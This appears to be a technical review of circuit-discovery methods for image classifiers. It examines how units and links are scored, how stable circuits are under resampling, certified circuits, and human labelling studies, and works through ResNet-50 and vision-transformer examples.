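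Kowal and colleagues tested the concepts by subtracting one randomly chosen concept per layer. Across 50 classes, accuracy fell faster than when they subtracted random directions of the same size. This result supports the concepts, but the test did not measure the links between them.

To test the links, they averaged the weights along all paths from a concept to the class and compared the average with the class logits of the concept's regions. The two measures were positively correlated in several networks. But the comparison used the sum of the logits without dividing by the number of regions. If each region has a logit of 2, a concept with 100 regions totals 200 and one with 20 regions totals 40, although both concepts support the class equally well. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect how common a concept is. The test also doesn't change any link, so it can't establish that one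 concept causes another.

In ResNet-50, about ten concepts per class were found in the first of four layers and about three in the last. In all the networks, the concepts near the output were often just the object and its background. Finding the concepts and links for four layers took 15 minutes on one graphics processor, but covering all layers took 36 hours.

Kwon and colleagues object that these concepts don't match the structure of the network, which makes it hard to find exactly where a concept emerges. This is partly right, because a concept in ResNet-50's last layer is a list of 2,048 numbers and a small set of channels may not account for it, so a researcher can't pick out units and set them to zero. But the method does identify the layer and the region of the picture, and the researcher can remove the concept by subtracting its direction.

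GCC has the opposite weakness. It names exact units, but if a concept is spread over 50 of them, no single unit locates it. Units are convenient for editing or pruning the network, while directions fit better if most units have several meanings. Users in Kwon and colleagues' study mostly preferred GCC, but that doesn't show which description is closer to what the network computes.

### Whole paths through a vision transformer

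GCC scores links one at a time, so it can join strong links into a path that doesn't pass a signal along. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by scoring a set of units together. Its path contains one hidden dimension from the feed-forward part of every layer, the same kind of unit that GCC uses in transformers.

They required one unit per layer because ranking units separately gave uneven results. The highest-ranked units were concentrated in almost opposite layers in a standard vision transformer and in one pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images, although the two networks have nearly the same structure.

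Their joint attribution score scales all the chosen units together from zero to their actual activations and adds up the gradients of the correct class's probability along the way. With activations w(1) to w(N), the score is:

score = (w(1) + … + w(N)) × average of (g(1) + … + g(N))

Each g is the slope of the class probability with respect to one of the units, and the average is taken over 20 steps from zero to the full activations. A single unit's score is approximately the fall in probability when that unit is set to zero, because of the same relation that connects zero-masking with the average gradient.

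For several units, the score does not equal the drop in probability from setting them all to zero. Suppose the probability is 0.1 × w(1) + 0.3 × w(2), where the activations w(1) and w(2) are 2 and 1. Setting both units to zero lowers the probability by 0.5, but the score is (2 + 1) × (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.2, because the formula multiplies each activation by every unit's slope. Multiplying each activation only by its own average slope would give the correct 0.5. This also explains how the average score for one network could be 1.0086, although a probability can't fall by more than 1.

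The program can't test every path, because 12 layers of 3,072 units have about 10⁴² paths. It therefore picks the unit with the highest score in the first layer, then the unit in the second layer that gives the highest joint score with it, and continues to the last layer. It can't change an earlier choice, so it misses any better path that starts with a different first unit.

Scoring every candidate separately takes about 737,000 passes per image. Wang, Liu and colleagues computed the gradients in parallel and needed 10 to 20 hours per experiment on A40 graphics processors. That is far too little time to run separate passes on 50,000 validation images, so their program presumably scales many candidates at once.

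One test set all the units in the paths to zero, and another doubled them. The baselines were the most active unit in each layer and an earlier gradient method called Influence Pattern. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Network | Most active units set to zero | Influence Pattern set to zero | Joint path set to zero | Joint path doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | +0.07 | −0.50 | −2.40 | +2.04 |
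| ViT-B-32 | −0.15 | −1.24 | −3.81 | +3.06 |
| ViT-L-32 | +0.16 | −1.41 | −5.28 | +5.02 |
| MAE-B-16 | −2.80 | −15.67 | −26.50 | +7.28 |

The path in ViT-B-16 contains 12 of 36,864 units, or about 0.03%, so a loss of 2.4 points is substantial. As in the CatFish experiment, high activation alone was a poor guide to which units matter. This makes it less likely that GCC's circuits matter only because their units are active, but doesn't rule it out, because GCC's root units are unusually active for the given picture rather than simply the most active in their layer.

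The gains from doubling are less impressive than they look, because the search uses each picture's correct class to find units that support that class. Doubling those units pushes the network towards the right answer, but nobody could improve the network this way without already knowing the answer.

Wang, Liu and colleagues also ran a test that resembles a sufficiency test. For each class, they used 40 pictures to choose the five best units per layer, silenced every other hidden dimension, and measured accuracy on the class's other ten pictures. When they did this in all 12 layers, accuracy was 54.1% with units chosen by joint paths and 53.2% with the most active units.

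The joint score's large advantage in the first test has almost disappeared here. Both figures may also overstate what the kept units can do, because the experimenters chose the units for a class and then tested them only on pictures of that class. A network that had become biased towards "zebra" would do well on pictures of zebras, and testing it on other classes would reveal the bias.

A path of this kind is also not a circuit in GCC's sense, because the score measures the units' joint effect on the class rather than the links between them. The unit chosen in layer 5 might influence the output without affecting the unit chosen in layer 6. GCC measures each link but not the combined effect. A researcher could run both methods on the same network to check whether the units on a path depend on one another.

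### Patching with a picture whose object is missing

Vi-CD, by Żukowska and colleagues, connects whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks. It replaces activations with values from an edited copy of the picture instead of with zero. Software makes the copy by cutting out the object and filling the gap with a plausible background.

Suppose a head adds 5 to a later block's input on a picture of a zebra and 4 on a copy with the zebra removed. Zero-masking the head changes the input by 5, but replacing its output with its value on the copy changes the input by only 1, the part that depends on the zebra. The other 4 might come from the grass or be the same on every picture.

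Żukowska and colleagues make this replacement edge by edge. The input to receiver v is a sum over the parts u that precede it:

input(v) = sum of [i × r(u, original) + (1 − i) × r(u, copy)]

Here r is what u adds to the residual stream. The switch i is 1 if the edge from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't.

To limit the number of edges, the heads of one layer share one receiving node but have separate sending nodes. In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, this leaves 2,041 edges if each feed-forward block also receives from the heads in its own layer. GCC's graph is much finer, since two neighbouring layers of 3,072 hidden dimensions each have about 9.4 million possible links between them alone.

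The search starts with all edges and goes through them one by one, replacing each edge's contribution with the one from the copy and measuring the change in the logit of the target class. If the change is below a threshold, the edge is left out for the rest of the search. Otherwise, it is restored. An appendix says that the edges below the threshold are kept, but that must be a mistake, because those edges make the least difference.

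Removing edges one after another helps when sources can substitute for each other. For example, suppose both sources of the earlier target, min(1, a + b), are at 1, and the replacement value is zero for simplicity. Removing a first doesn't change the target, so the search leaves a out. Removing b then lowers the target from 1 to 0, so the search keeps b. The sequential search therefore finds one of the two sources, while GCC misses both. Which one it finds depends on the order, which may partly explain why repeated runs of Vi-CD give circuits that only partly overlap.

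For each class, Żukowska and colleagues used 128 pictures that the intact network classifies correctly. They set a separate threshold for each class so that the circuit keeps more than 80% of the performance. The thresholds for ViT-B ranged from about 0.016 to 0.072. If every edge requires one run on all 128 pictures, a single circuit takes about 261,000 forward passes. They name the amount of computation as a practical limitation.

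In their sufficiency test, only the circuit's edges carry information from the original picture. Circuits for ViT-B classified the target class almost perfectly with fewer than 10% of the edges, which would be about 200 by the count above. Results were similar for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. This is much stronger evidence that a circuit can classify images on its own than GCC's necessity test provides, because that test leaves most of the network running.

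The main comparisons were with two gradient methods from research on language models. Edge attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the difference between an edge's values on the two pictures, and a refined version averages the gradient over several steps. Vi-CD's circuits were about a tenth the size of equally accurate ones from the refined version. Using 3, 5 or 10 steps made little difference. The simple version did barely better than removing edges at random.

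Vi-CD differs from the gradient methods in two ways. It measures effects instead of estimating them, and it scores each edge after removing the earlier ones, while the gradient methods score all edges on the intact network. Its tenfold advantage therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the edge experiment in ResNet-50, where the gradient did slightly better than silencing. Removing each edge on its own from the intact network, as GCC does with units, would show how much of the advantage comes from measuring alone. Żukowska and colleagues did not compare Vi-CD with GCC.

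It is also unclear how many classes the result is based on. The main text refers to every ImageNet class, an appendix refers to the ten classes of Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, and the list of thresholds covers 20 classes. Accuracy on the target class alone doesn't rule out a bias towards that class, but pictures of other classes could be used to test for one.

A steering experiment by Żukowska and colleagues gives more specific evidence. They found circuits in OpenCLIP that respond to misleading words written on pictures, then weakened the signal that the words add along these circuits. They increased the strength of this intervention until the attacks succeeded about 90% less often, so the defence's success is partly a result of how they chose the strength. The side effect on clean pictures is more informative. Accuracy fell only from 57.0% to 55.8% for large text, but from 57.1%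 to 49.9% for text around the border. Random circuits of the same size did not give the same protection.

GCC can't adopt the same replacement, because the copy without the object still has the original background. A circuit for the sky behind a bird would respond almost identically to both pictures, so patching would hardly affect it. Żukowska and colleagues want this, since it keeps their circuits focused on the object. To trace the sky with this method, a researcher would need a copy with the sky painted out, and so would have to know in advance that the sky is of interest.

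### Means, random values and the best constant

A researcher who has no suitable second picture can replace an activation with its average, with its value on a randomly chosen picture, or with the constant that does the least damage. Li and Janson proposed the last option and called it optimal ablation.

Replacing a unit's value with the best constant never does more damage on average than replacing it with zero, its average, or its value on a randomly chosen picture. Zero and the average are both constants, so neither can do less damage than the best one. A randomly chosen picture supplies a different constant each time, and the average damage over many constants can't be lower than the damage from the best.

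For example, suppose a unit has the values 2, 4 and 12 on three equally common kinds of picture, and replacing its value with a constant c causes average damage of 1 + |c − 4|.

| Replacement | Value | Average damage |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 5 |
| Average activation | 6 | 3 |
| Activation on a random picture | 2, 4 or 12 | 4.3 |
| Best constant | 4 | 1 |

Setting the unit to zero does 5 points of damage. Replacing it with the best constant still does 1 point, because a constant carries no information about the picture. Li and Janson call this part deletion. The other 4 points come from giving later layers a misleading value, so a researcher who measured only the total would overestimate the unit's importance by a factor of five.

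Most of the measured evidence against setting units to zero comes from experiments on GPT-2, a language model, by Li and Janson and by Wang, Variengien and colleagues. GPT-2 lacks the ReLUs that often set units to zero in many convolutional networks even without intervention.

The image experiments with other replacements don't settle whether the replacement value affects the resulting edges. Rajaram and colleagues used activations from a banana picture for the car circuit and zero for CatFish, but the network and the test also differed between the two. The missing experiment would trace circuits for the same pictures with different replacement values and compare the edges.

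Using the average would take little extra compute, because the run over the dataset that finds GCC's root units can also store each unit's average. The best constant is harder to use, because it requires a definition of damage, and GCC scores a link without measuring the classifier's performance. The researcher also has to fit the constant on many pictures, because on a single picture the constant that does the least damage would usually be close to the unit's actual activation, and every score would be close to zero.

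Another option is to set a unit to zero only when its activation is within a certain range. This could help with units that have several meanings, such as the one in ResNet-50 that responds to both lipstick and boars. If lipstick usually produced activations from 2 to 4 and boars from 6 to 9, zeroing only the values from 6 to 9 would remove the response to boars and keep the response to lipstick.

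In a convolutional network, the researcher could apply the rule separately at each position of the activation map. On a picture with lipstick on the left and a boar on the right, this would silence the unit only on the right side. The approach fails if the activation ranges for lipstick and boars overlap. A small or faint boar might produce an activation of 3, which is within the lipstick range, so the rule would leave it unchanged and the boar would still influence later units.

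## Repeating the discovery on changed data

The silencing experiments and the comparisons between scores evaluate circuits that researchers found from a single set of pictures. If a circuit carries the concept "crocodile", a second search with different crocodile pictures should find roughly the same circuit. If it finds a different one, the first circuit may depend on details of the pictures, such as a river bank that most of them showed.

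The usual measure of agreement between two circuits is the Jaccard index, which is the number of units or edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them. For example, two circuits of 200 edges each that share 150 have 250 distinct edges between them, so their index is 0.6. If they share 178, it is about 0.8.

High agreement doesn't show that a circuit is correct. A method that always picked the units with the largest weights, without using the pictures, would find the same circuit every time. Repeated discovery can therefore add to the silencing tests but not replace them.

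### Keeping only the stable units

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, built repetition into the search itself. Their procedure works with any discovery method that takes a set of pictures and returns a list of units or edges. For ResNet-101, they used 50 ImageNet pictures for each of 100 classes and searched among the 3,840 channels at the ends of the four groups of blocks. Their discovery method scores every channel on the pictures and keeps the highest-scoring share of each layer. The procedure for one class is:

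1. Delete each of the 50 pictures with a probability of 0.6, which leaves about 20.
2. Run the discovery method on the remaining pictures and record the units it selects.
3. Repeat both steps 1,000 times with new random deletions.
4. Count the runs that selected each unit.
5. Include a unit if its selection probability is reliably above 0.95, and exclude it if the probability is reliably below 0.05.
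6. Abstain on all other units, which also leaves them out of the circuit.

A unit has to appear in at least 982 of the 1,000 runs. Anani and colleagues calculate this minimum with the binomial formula, allowing a 0.1% risk of error divided among all the units. A count of 950 is not enough, because the runs only estimate the selection probability.

The rule favours units that matter on every picture over units that matter a lot on a few. Suppose a unit for watch faces scores 0.8 on all 50 pictures of watches, while a unit for hands scores 4 on ten of them and 0 on the rest. Both average 0.8. If the discovery method keeps units that average above 0.7, it selects the watch-face unit in every run, but selects the hands unit only when enough of the ten pictures remain after the deletion. The procedure therefore abstains on the hands unit.

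Anani and colleagues found this pattern in their circuit for digital watches. The stable units responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the units the procedure abstained on responded to hands and wrists. The researchers call such units spurious, but instability alone doesn't show that they are, because the classifier may use wrists to recognise watches in pictures where wrists appear.

Repeating the discovery adds little computing time. A unit's score on one picture does not depend on the other pictures, so the program computes each score once and repeats only the averaging and ranking. For one class, 1,000 runs took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 second for a single run.

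### The guarantee and its radius

The procedure comes with a guarantee about edits to the set of pictures, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one picture. If a researcher replaces one picture, the replacement makes no difference in the 60% of runs that delete it, so a unit's selection probability can change by at most 0.4. A unit that started above 0.95 therefore stays above 0.55, and the discovery method still selects it in most runs.

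With r edits, a run deletes all the edited pictures with a probability of p^r, where p is the deletion rate. The selection probability can then change by at most 1 − p^r. If t is the threshold, it stays above one half as long as r is no larger than:

log(1.5 − t) / log(p)

For a threshold of 0.95 and a deletion rate of 0.6, this is log(0.55) / log(0.6) = 1.17. Edits come in whole numbers, so the guarantee covers one edit to the 50 pictures. Two edits could lower the probability from 0.95 to 0.31.

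Anani and colleagues prove that an included unit keeps its majority after such an edit, but not that it passes the 0.95 threshold again. A unit that drops to 0.55 would still have most of the votes, but a new run of the procedure would abstain on it. The proof therefore does not establish their claim that the certified circuit itself stays the same.

A higher deletion rate covers more edits but leaves fewer pictures for each run. At a rate of 0.99, the formula allows 59 edits, but each run would keep an average of only half a picture from a set of 50. Accuracy fell sharply when Anani and colleagues tried this. With 1,000 pictures per class, about ten remain in each run, and the certified circuits again outperformed ordinary ones.

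### Accuracy of the certified circuits

To test whether a circuit is sufficient, Anani and colleagues set all other channels at the ends of the four groups to zero and measured accuracy on pictures of the circuit's own class. The table gives the results for ResNet-101 when the discovery method ranks channels by relevance, a gradient-based estimate of their importance.

| Test pictures | Accuracy, whole network | Accuracy, ordinary circuit | Accuracy, certified circuit | Units kept, ordinary | Units kept, certified |
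|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.700 | 0.336 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.400 | 0.342 |
| OOD-CV | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.400 | 0.269 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.700 | 0.416 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.700 | 0.417 |

ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that standard classifiers get wrong. OOD-CV shows familiar objects in unusual settings, poses and weather. The ImageNet-C pictures used here are blurred. ImageNet-O shows objects that belong to none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

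On ImageNet, the certified circuits were more accurate than the ordinary ones and had less than half as many units. However, the test pictures in that row are the same 50 per class that the search used. The accuracies in every row are also the best across all the circuit sizes Anani and colleagues tried, which inflates the results for both kinds of circuit.

The strict threshold contributes to the gain, beyond any effect of averaging over 1,000 runs. To separate the two, Anani and colleagues built circuits from every unit that appeared in more than half of the runs. These majority circuits were better than ordinary circuits but clearly worse than certified ones.

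The gain also depends on how the discovery method ranks units. When it ranked them by activation, certification raised accuracy on ImageNet only from 0.80 to 0.82, and on ImageNet-A from 0.20 to 0.36. When it ranked them by their position on each picture, the gains were smaller. In the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the best accuracies of certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about 2 percentage points.

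### How a circuit can beat the whole network

The certified circuits are far more accurate than the network they come from, especially on ImageNet-A (0.94 against 0.07). Anani and colleagues attribute this to the removal of competing and spurious features. The gain may instead come from a bias towards the circuit's own class, which the test rewards because it includes only pictures of that class, as does the path experiment by Wang, Liu and colleagues. This explanation is an inference, and Anani and colleagues report no test of it.

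Suppose that on a picture of a crocodile with a bird, the crocodile units add 3 to the crocodile logit and the bird units add 5 to the bird logit. The whole network predicts "bird". A circuit without the bird units has a crocodile logit of 3 and a bird logit of 0, so it correctly predicts "crocodile". On a picture that shows only a bird, the crocodile units might still add 0.5 to the crocodile logit. The bird logit would still be 0, so the circuit would again predict "crocodile".

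The ImageNet-O results fit this explanation. No picture in ImageNet-O shows an object from the 1,000 classes, yet the certified circuits gave the class counted as correct 98% of the time. Until someone tests the circuits on pictures of other classes, the rise from 0.83 to 0.95 is weak evidence that certified circuits represent their concepts better, because stricter selection may also have made them more biased.

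### Different circuits for the same class

Vi-CD, the edge-by-edge search in vision transformers, also finds different circuits when the pictures change. Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search 20 times per class, with a different sample of 128 pictures each time. Circuits for the same class had Jaccard indices of 0.6 to 0.8. Of the edges, 34.5% appeared in at least 90% of the runs, and edges that start at attention heads were the least stable.

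The circuits overlapped more within a class than between classes. The sets of edges found in every run also overlapped strongly between dog breeds, but much less between dogs and unrelated objects. The stable part of a circuit therefore carries some information about the class.

Żukowska and colleagues interpret the remaining differences as redundancy, meaning that several overlapping subgraphs can perform the same function. This is plausible, because when two parts can substitute for each other, Vi-CD keeps only one. They also mention randomness in the search, where small early differences can grow. Chance differences between samples must also contribute, because the overlap rose steadily as they increased the sample from 8 pictures to 128.

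Cutting edges can help distinguish these explanations. If two runs found edges that can substitute for each other, cutting the edges unique to one run should do little damage, while cutting both sets together should do a lot. If the unique edges are noise, cutting both sets should also do little damage. Repeating the search on identical pictures would show how much variation comes from the search alone.

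Research on language models has found similar instability. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of replacing single edges in GPT-2 small. An edge's effect typically varied across inputs by about half its average. They then resampled the inputs 100 times for several models and tasks and used a gradient method to find circuits. The circuits' average Jaccard index was 0.561.

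Méloux and colleagues suggest a preliminary standard, which is to call a circuit stable if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Most of the Vi-CD circuits would not meet this standard, although the comparison is rough because the two groups sampled their data differently. Méloux and colleagues also caution that instability is consistent with several equally valid circuits but does not prove that they exist.

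### A repeated-discovery test for GCC

Kwon and colleagues do not report repeating their GCC search on changed data, and the results for certified circuits don't apply to GCC. Those results came from ranking single units by relevance, activation or rank, whereas GCC scores links between units by setting a unit to zero. Anani and colleagues also started from 50 pictures of a class. GCC traces a circuit from one query image, so random deletion at a rate of 0.6 would leave it with no picture in 60% of the runs.

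GCC uses a large set of reference images only to choose roots and calculate the semantic flow score. The sensitivity score depends on the query image. A test therefore has to vary the reference images and the query image separately.

A researcher could keep the query fixed, delete a random half of the 50,000 reference images, and trace the circuits again. Some roots would change. For example, a unit for which the query ranks 490th, just inside the top 1%, would remain a root in only about two thirds of the runs.

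Weak links would change too. Suppose each unit has a list of ten images and the cut-off requires only one shared image. A link with one shared image loses it in half of the runs, although another may replace it as lower-ranked images move up the lists. A link with five shared images loses all of them in 1 of 32 runs. Repetition would therefore remove many of the links that pass the cut-off by chance.

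Varying the query image is harder, because two pictures of crocodiles may have different roots. Fixing the root avoids this problem. Each unit is a root for 500 of the 50,000 images, which can serve as its concept dataset. Tracing from that root on each of these images would show how often each edge reappears. Some variation is likely, because a source's effect on a target depends on the rest of the target's input.

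The 500 pictures would also allow certification. The researcher would average the sensitivity scores over the pictures, build one circuit from the averages, and repeat this with pictures deleted at random. A deletion rate of 0.9 would leave about 50 pictures per run. With a threshold of 0.95, the formula gives 5.67, so the guarantee would cover five edits.

Averaging can mix distinct circuits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different sentence templates for the same task activate distinct circuits in language models, so it runs discovery separately for each template. Images of crocodiles in water and on land might also need separate runs. Kwon and colleagues warn that one concept may be spread over several pathways, especially with strict cut-offs.

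The comparison of edges also needs a baseline. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a study of one language model on one task, circuits had an instability of 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. Random edges would be too easy a baseline for GCC, because ResNet-50 has about 17 million possible edges between neighbouring analysed layers, so two small random sets would hardly ever overlap. Random edges between units that are active on the picture would be a harder baseline.

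In a ResNet, the researcher should count links between channels with the same number separately. Because of the skip connection, these links would often be found again even if the rest of the circuit changed completely.

Units and edges also need separate Jaccard indices. If the repeated discovery finds the same units but different edges, a researcher could still use the circuit to identify relevant units, but not to trace how the signal travels between them.

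## Human judgement and worked images

A circuit is only a list of unit numbers and links, even if it reappears in every repeated search. People give the units names such as "sky" or "wheel" after looking at the images that activate them, so part of the evidence for GCC depends on how people interpret its diagrams.

### How a unit gets its label

Kwon and colleagues draw each circuit as a Sankey diagram, a flow chart in which thicker bands represent higher sensitivity scores. Next to each unit's number they place four crops, from four of the ten validation images that activate the unit most. Kwon and colleagues make each crop as follows:

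1. Enlarge the unit's activation map to the size of the image and blur it.
2. Mark the positions where the activation is above a threshold.
3. Draw a box around the largest connected marked region and cut it out.
4. Darken the parts of the crop that are below the threshold.

A person then looks at the crops and describes what they have in common. A red outline on the query image marks the region where the root unit is active.

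A unit's label is based on its top ten images, which are 0.02% of the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set, but the unit can be a root for any query in its top 500. The label may therefore describe something that isn't in the query. For example, one ResNet-50 unit responds to both lipstick and boars. If boars always activated it more strongly, all ten images would show boars, and a picture of lipstick that ranked 300th would get a circuit labelled "boar". The red outline could reveal this mistake for the root, but later units in the circuit have no outline.

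If the ten images were split evenly between lipstick and boars, a random choice of four would include both about 95% of the time. Kwon and colleagues do not say how they choose the four, and picking the four most similar crops would hide one of the meanings.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that people found features easier to interpret when the display included the most active patch and the class as well as the top image. The same study compared raw units with features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, most of which are zero on any one image. Raters scored 640 displays per layer as interpretable (1), maybe (0.5) or not (0), without knowing which kind they were seeing. They found the features more interpretable, which suggests that GCC's use of raw units makes labelling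 harder in transformers.

### From blue tones to decorative objects

For a picture of a peacock, Kwon and colleagues show a circuit that runs through the first four analysed layers of ResNet-50. The last column of the table gives the width of the square of the picture that a single activation depends on, calculated from the filter sizes and step lengths in PyTorch's version of the network. The picture is 224 pixels wide.

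| Layer | Description by Kwon and colleagues | Width in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, block 1 | broad blue tones | 19 |
| Group 1, block 2 | blue scales and textured blue surfaces | 27 |
| Group 1, block 3 | blue scales and textured blue surfaces | 35 |
| Group 2, block 1 | blue patterns on decorative objects | 43 |

A square 43 pixels wide covers less than 4% of the picture, so the last unit can respond to a blue pattern but usually can't detect the object it decorates. The crop can be much larger, because it covers a whole region of neighbouring active positions. A person may therefore recognise a decorative object in the crop and include it in the label, although the unit responds only to small pieces of the object's surface.

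In later layers, the crop can be too small instead. An activation in ResNet-50's last block depends on a square 427 pixels wide, which is larger than the picture. If a unit's crops all show clocks, its activation might also depend on something outside the crop, such as the wall of a building.

The second circuit is from ViT-B/32, for a picture of a cauliflower. Its root responds to round shapes, including a ball, a flower and a hot air balloon. Units further along respond to more structured forms, such as a turtle shell, and to round objects such as cherry tomatoes. Here too, the crops may leave out part of what a unit depends on, because attention can bring in information from anywhere in the picture.

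Kwon and colleagues find the same progression from simple to complex concepts in both circuits, but the peacock circuit fits this description better. A hot air balloon isn't simpler than a cherry tomato, so the cauliflower circuit mainly shows a response to round shapes that persists throughout the circuit. In a third example, from the ResNet-50 trained on bird species, a response to red and orange starts on part of the bird and expands to the whole bird.

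A researcher could test for a progression by removing the layer numbers and asking people to put the crops in order. If they did no better than chance, the progression would probably come from the descriptions rather than the units.

### The scoreboard and the repeated channel numbers

GCC finds 17 circuits in ResNet-50 for a picture of a scoreboard. Kwon and colleagues show three of them and label them as background sky, flags and a clock. They also show three of the 11 circuits for a window screen. They do not say how they chose these six, so the other 22 may be harder to interpret.

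Kwon and colleagues print the channel numbers of the units in these six circuits, and many numbers repeat from block to block. Channel 861 appears in four successive blocks of the third group. Channels 618, 1374, 1617 and 1804 each appear in all three blocks of the last group. Of the 25 channel numbers printed for blocks that lead into a plain skip path, 16 appear again in the next block. With 1,024 or 2,048 channels per layer, so many repeats would almost never happen by chance.

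Each plain skip path carries a copy of its input forward, which explains the pattern. Channel 450 also fits this explanation, because it appears in the last two blocks of the third group but not in the first block of the last group, where a projection replaces the plain skip path.

The crops for such a channel will often look alike in every block. Much of this similarity may come from copying, although to a reader it looks like the network is actively preserving a concept.

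### The user study

Kwon and colleagues asked 33 people to judge GCC's diagrams and to compare GCC with Visual Concept Connectome, a method by Kowal and colleagues that links concepts spread over a whole layer.

| What participants judged | Result |
|---|---|
| Relevance of the circuit to the query image | 3.65 out of 5 |
| Diversity of the concepts found in one image | 4.0 out of 5 |
| Fit of a circuit to several query images | 4.45 out of 5 |
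| Connections between units, and between query and units | over 90% found them appropriate |
| Comparison with Visual Concept Connectome | 70% found GCC's concepts more meaningful and diverse |

Participants rated relevance lowest, and Kwon and colleagues suggest this is because GCC also traces backgrounds. Participants may have hesitated to call a sky circuit relevant to a scoreboard. Labels that don't match the query would also lower this rating, and the study doesn't separate the two causes.

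The preference for GCC is probably real, but its size is uncertain. If each of the 33 people gave one answer, 70% is 23 people, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 83%. The comparison also favours GCC on diversity, because GCC produces many circuits for one image, while the other method produces one graph for a whole class. Kwon and colleagues do not describe how they recruited the participants or whether the participants knew anything about neural networks.

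The study cannot show that the network uses the connections. People saw crops, which show only what activates each unit. Two units that both respond to wheels look like a sensible pair even if setting one to zero has no effect on the other.

GCC also filters for pairs that look sensible before participants see them. It uses the semantic flow score to remove targets that share few top images with the source, so the remaining units tend to have similar crops. If two linked units share six of their ten top images, and the researcher picks four of the ten at random for each unit, about one photograph on average will appear next to both. Participants who call this link appropriate are partly confirming that the filter works.

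The filter also hides the links participants would reject. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that some strong connections may be hard to interpret, and the network may rely on these as much as on those that look sensible.

A better study would mix in false links, pairing each source with a target that shares as many top images with it as the real target does but has a sensitivity score near zero. If participants approved of these links as often as the real ones, their approval would not be evidence that one unit depends on the other. Kwon and colleagues do not report such a control.

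### A schipperke misread as a soccer ball

The audit of a misclassified picture gives stronger evidence, because it changes the network's activations. ResNet-50 classified a picture of a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. Kwon and colleagues traced the picture's circuits in what they call the last residual block. They recorded how the schipperke logit changed when they set each circuit's units to zero and when they doubled them.

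Silencing a circuit whose crops look like soccer balls strongly raised the schipperke logit. Doubling a circuit for black objects raised it more than doubling any other circuit did. In the paper's caption, the two concepts are swapped, so the soccer ball is labelled as the correct one. Kwon and colleagues label them correctly on the project page.

Silencing a unit in the last analysed layer and doubling it change a logit by equal and opposite amounts, because the unit affects the logit only through its average activation and a single weight. Suppose a soccer ball unit has an average activation of 2 and a weight of −0.5 for "schipperke". It contributes −1 to that logit, so silencing it raises the logit by 1 and doubling it lowers the logit by 1. A researcher could calculate both changes by multiplying the average by the weight, without silencing the unit. The two interventions can give different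 information only for earlier units, whose effects pass through more ReLUs.

The audit can also reveal suppression, which GCC's own links leave out.

But a higher schipperke logit doesn't necessarily correct the classifier's answer, and Kwon and colleagues don't report whether either intervention changed the prediction. They also don't compare the circuits with random groups of equally active units, and a larger circuit may have a larger effect just because it has more units.

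KAIST (2025), the university where Kwon and colleagues work, claims in its research webzine that deactivating a circuit changed the prediction because the circuit's concept disappeared. Accuracy fell when they silenced circuits in transformers, so predictions did change. However, they do not report which concept disappeared in those cases, and for the schipperke they report only logits.

### Circuits shared by several classes

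GCC can also find concepts that images of different classes share. Kwon and colleagues found one circuit for radiating patterns, shared by a daisy and a peacock, and another for wheels, shared by tanks, minibuses and moving vans. They argue that such circuits are difficult to find with methods that start from a class score or use gradients, but the circuit for written text that Rajaram and colleagues found in CLIP is also shared across classes.

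A root shared by only two pictures is weak evidence. An average picture has about 151 roots in ResNet-50, so two unrelated pictures would share about 1.5 by chance. The person writing the label can also look for something the pictures have in common, and most pairs have something. Three unrelated pictures would share only about 0.015 roots by chance, which makes the wheel circuit harder to dismiss as a coincidence.

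Silencing the circuits would be a better test. If the wheel circuit carries information about wheels, silencing it should lower the logits for tanks, minibuses and moving vans on new pictures but have little effect on the classifier's output for pictures of dogs. Kwon and colleagues report no such test for either circuit.

### ViSAE and the birds on the wrong background

In *Inside the Visual Mind*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested named concepts by editing them and observing the effect on the prediction. Their toolbox, ViSAE, analyses vision transformers with sparse autoencoders. It uses CLIP's shared space for pictures and text to label each feature with a word from a fixed list of about 16,000 concepts. They probed the network with about 64,000 images.

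Li and colleagues score a connection between features in two successive layers in five steps:

1. Convert the earlier layer's activations into features.
2. Set one feature to zero.
3. Convert the features back into activations.
4. Run the next block and convert its output into features.
5. Measure how far each of these features has fallen.

This method is zero-masking applied to learned features instead of units. Zero is a more natural "off" value here because a feature is zero on most pictures. However, the extra conversion can introduce an error. Suppose a later feature has a value of 3 in the original network, 2.8 after the conversion alone, and 2 when the source is also set to zero. Setting the source to zero accounts for 0.8 of the fall, and the conversion accounts for the other 0.2. Both runs have to use the converted activations to separate the two effects.

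The main application is to Waterbirds, a dataset in which backgrounds mostly match the birds, so classifiers often misclassify waterbirds pictured against land. In one example, the network classified such a bird as a landbird with 54% confidence. The network's strongest features were "bird" at 7.09, "water" at 3.90, "tree" at 2.53 and "rock" at 2.46. Raising "tree" and "rock" to 5 increased the confidence in "landbird" to 94%. Setting both to zero changed the answer to "waterbird" with 89% confidence.

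This edit shows that the network used the two features on this picture, which a user study cannot establish. It does not test the connection scores, because anyone could make the same edit without knowing which features are linked.

*Inside the Visual Mind* reports that, over the whole dataset, editing concepts improved accuracy on the worst group by 48.2%, and that this was 23.8% better than existing methods. It is unclear whether these figures are percentage points or relative gains. A network that starts at 48% would reach about 96% if the improvement is in percentage points, and about 71% if it is relative.

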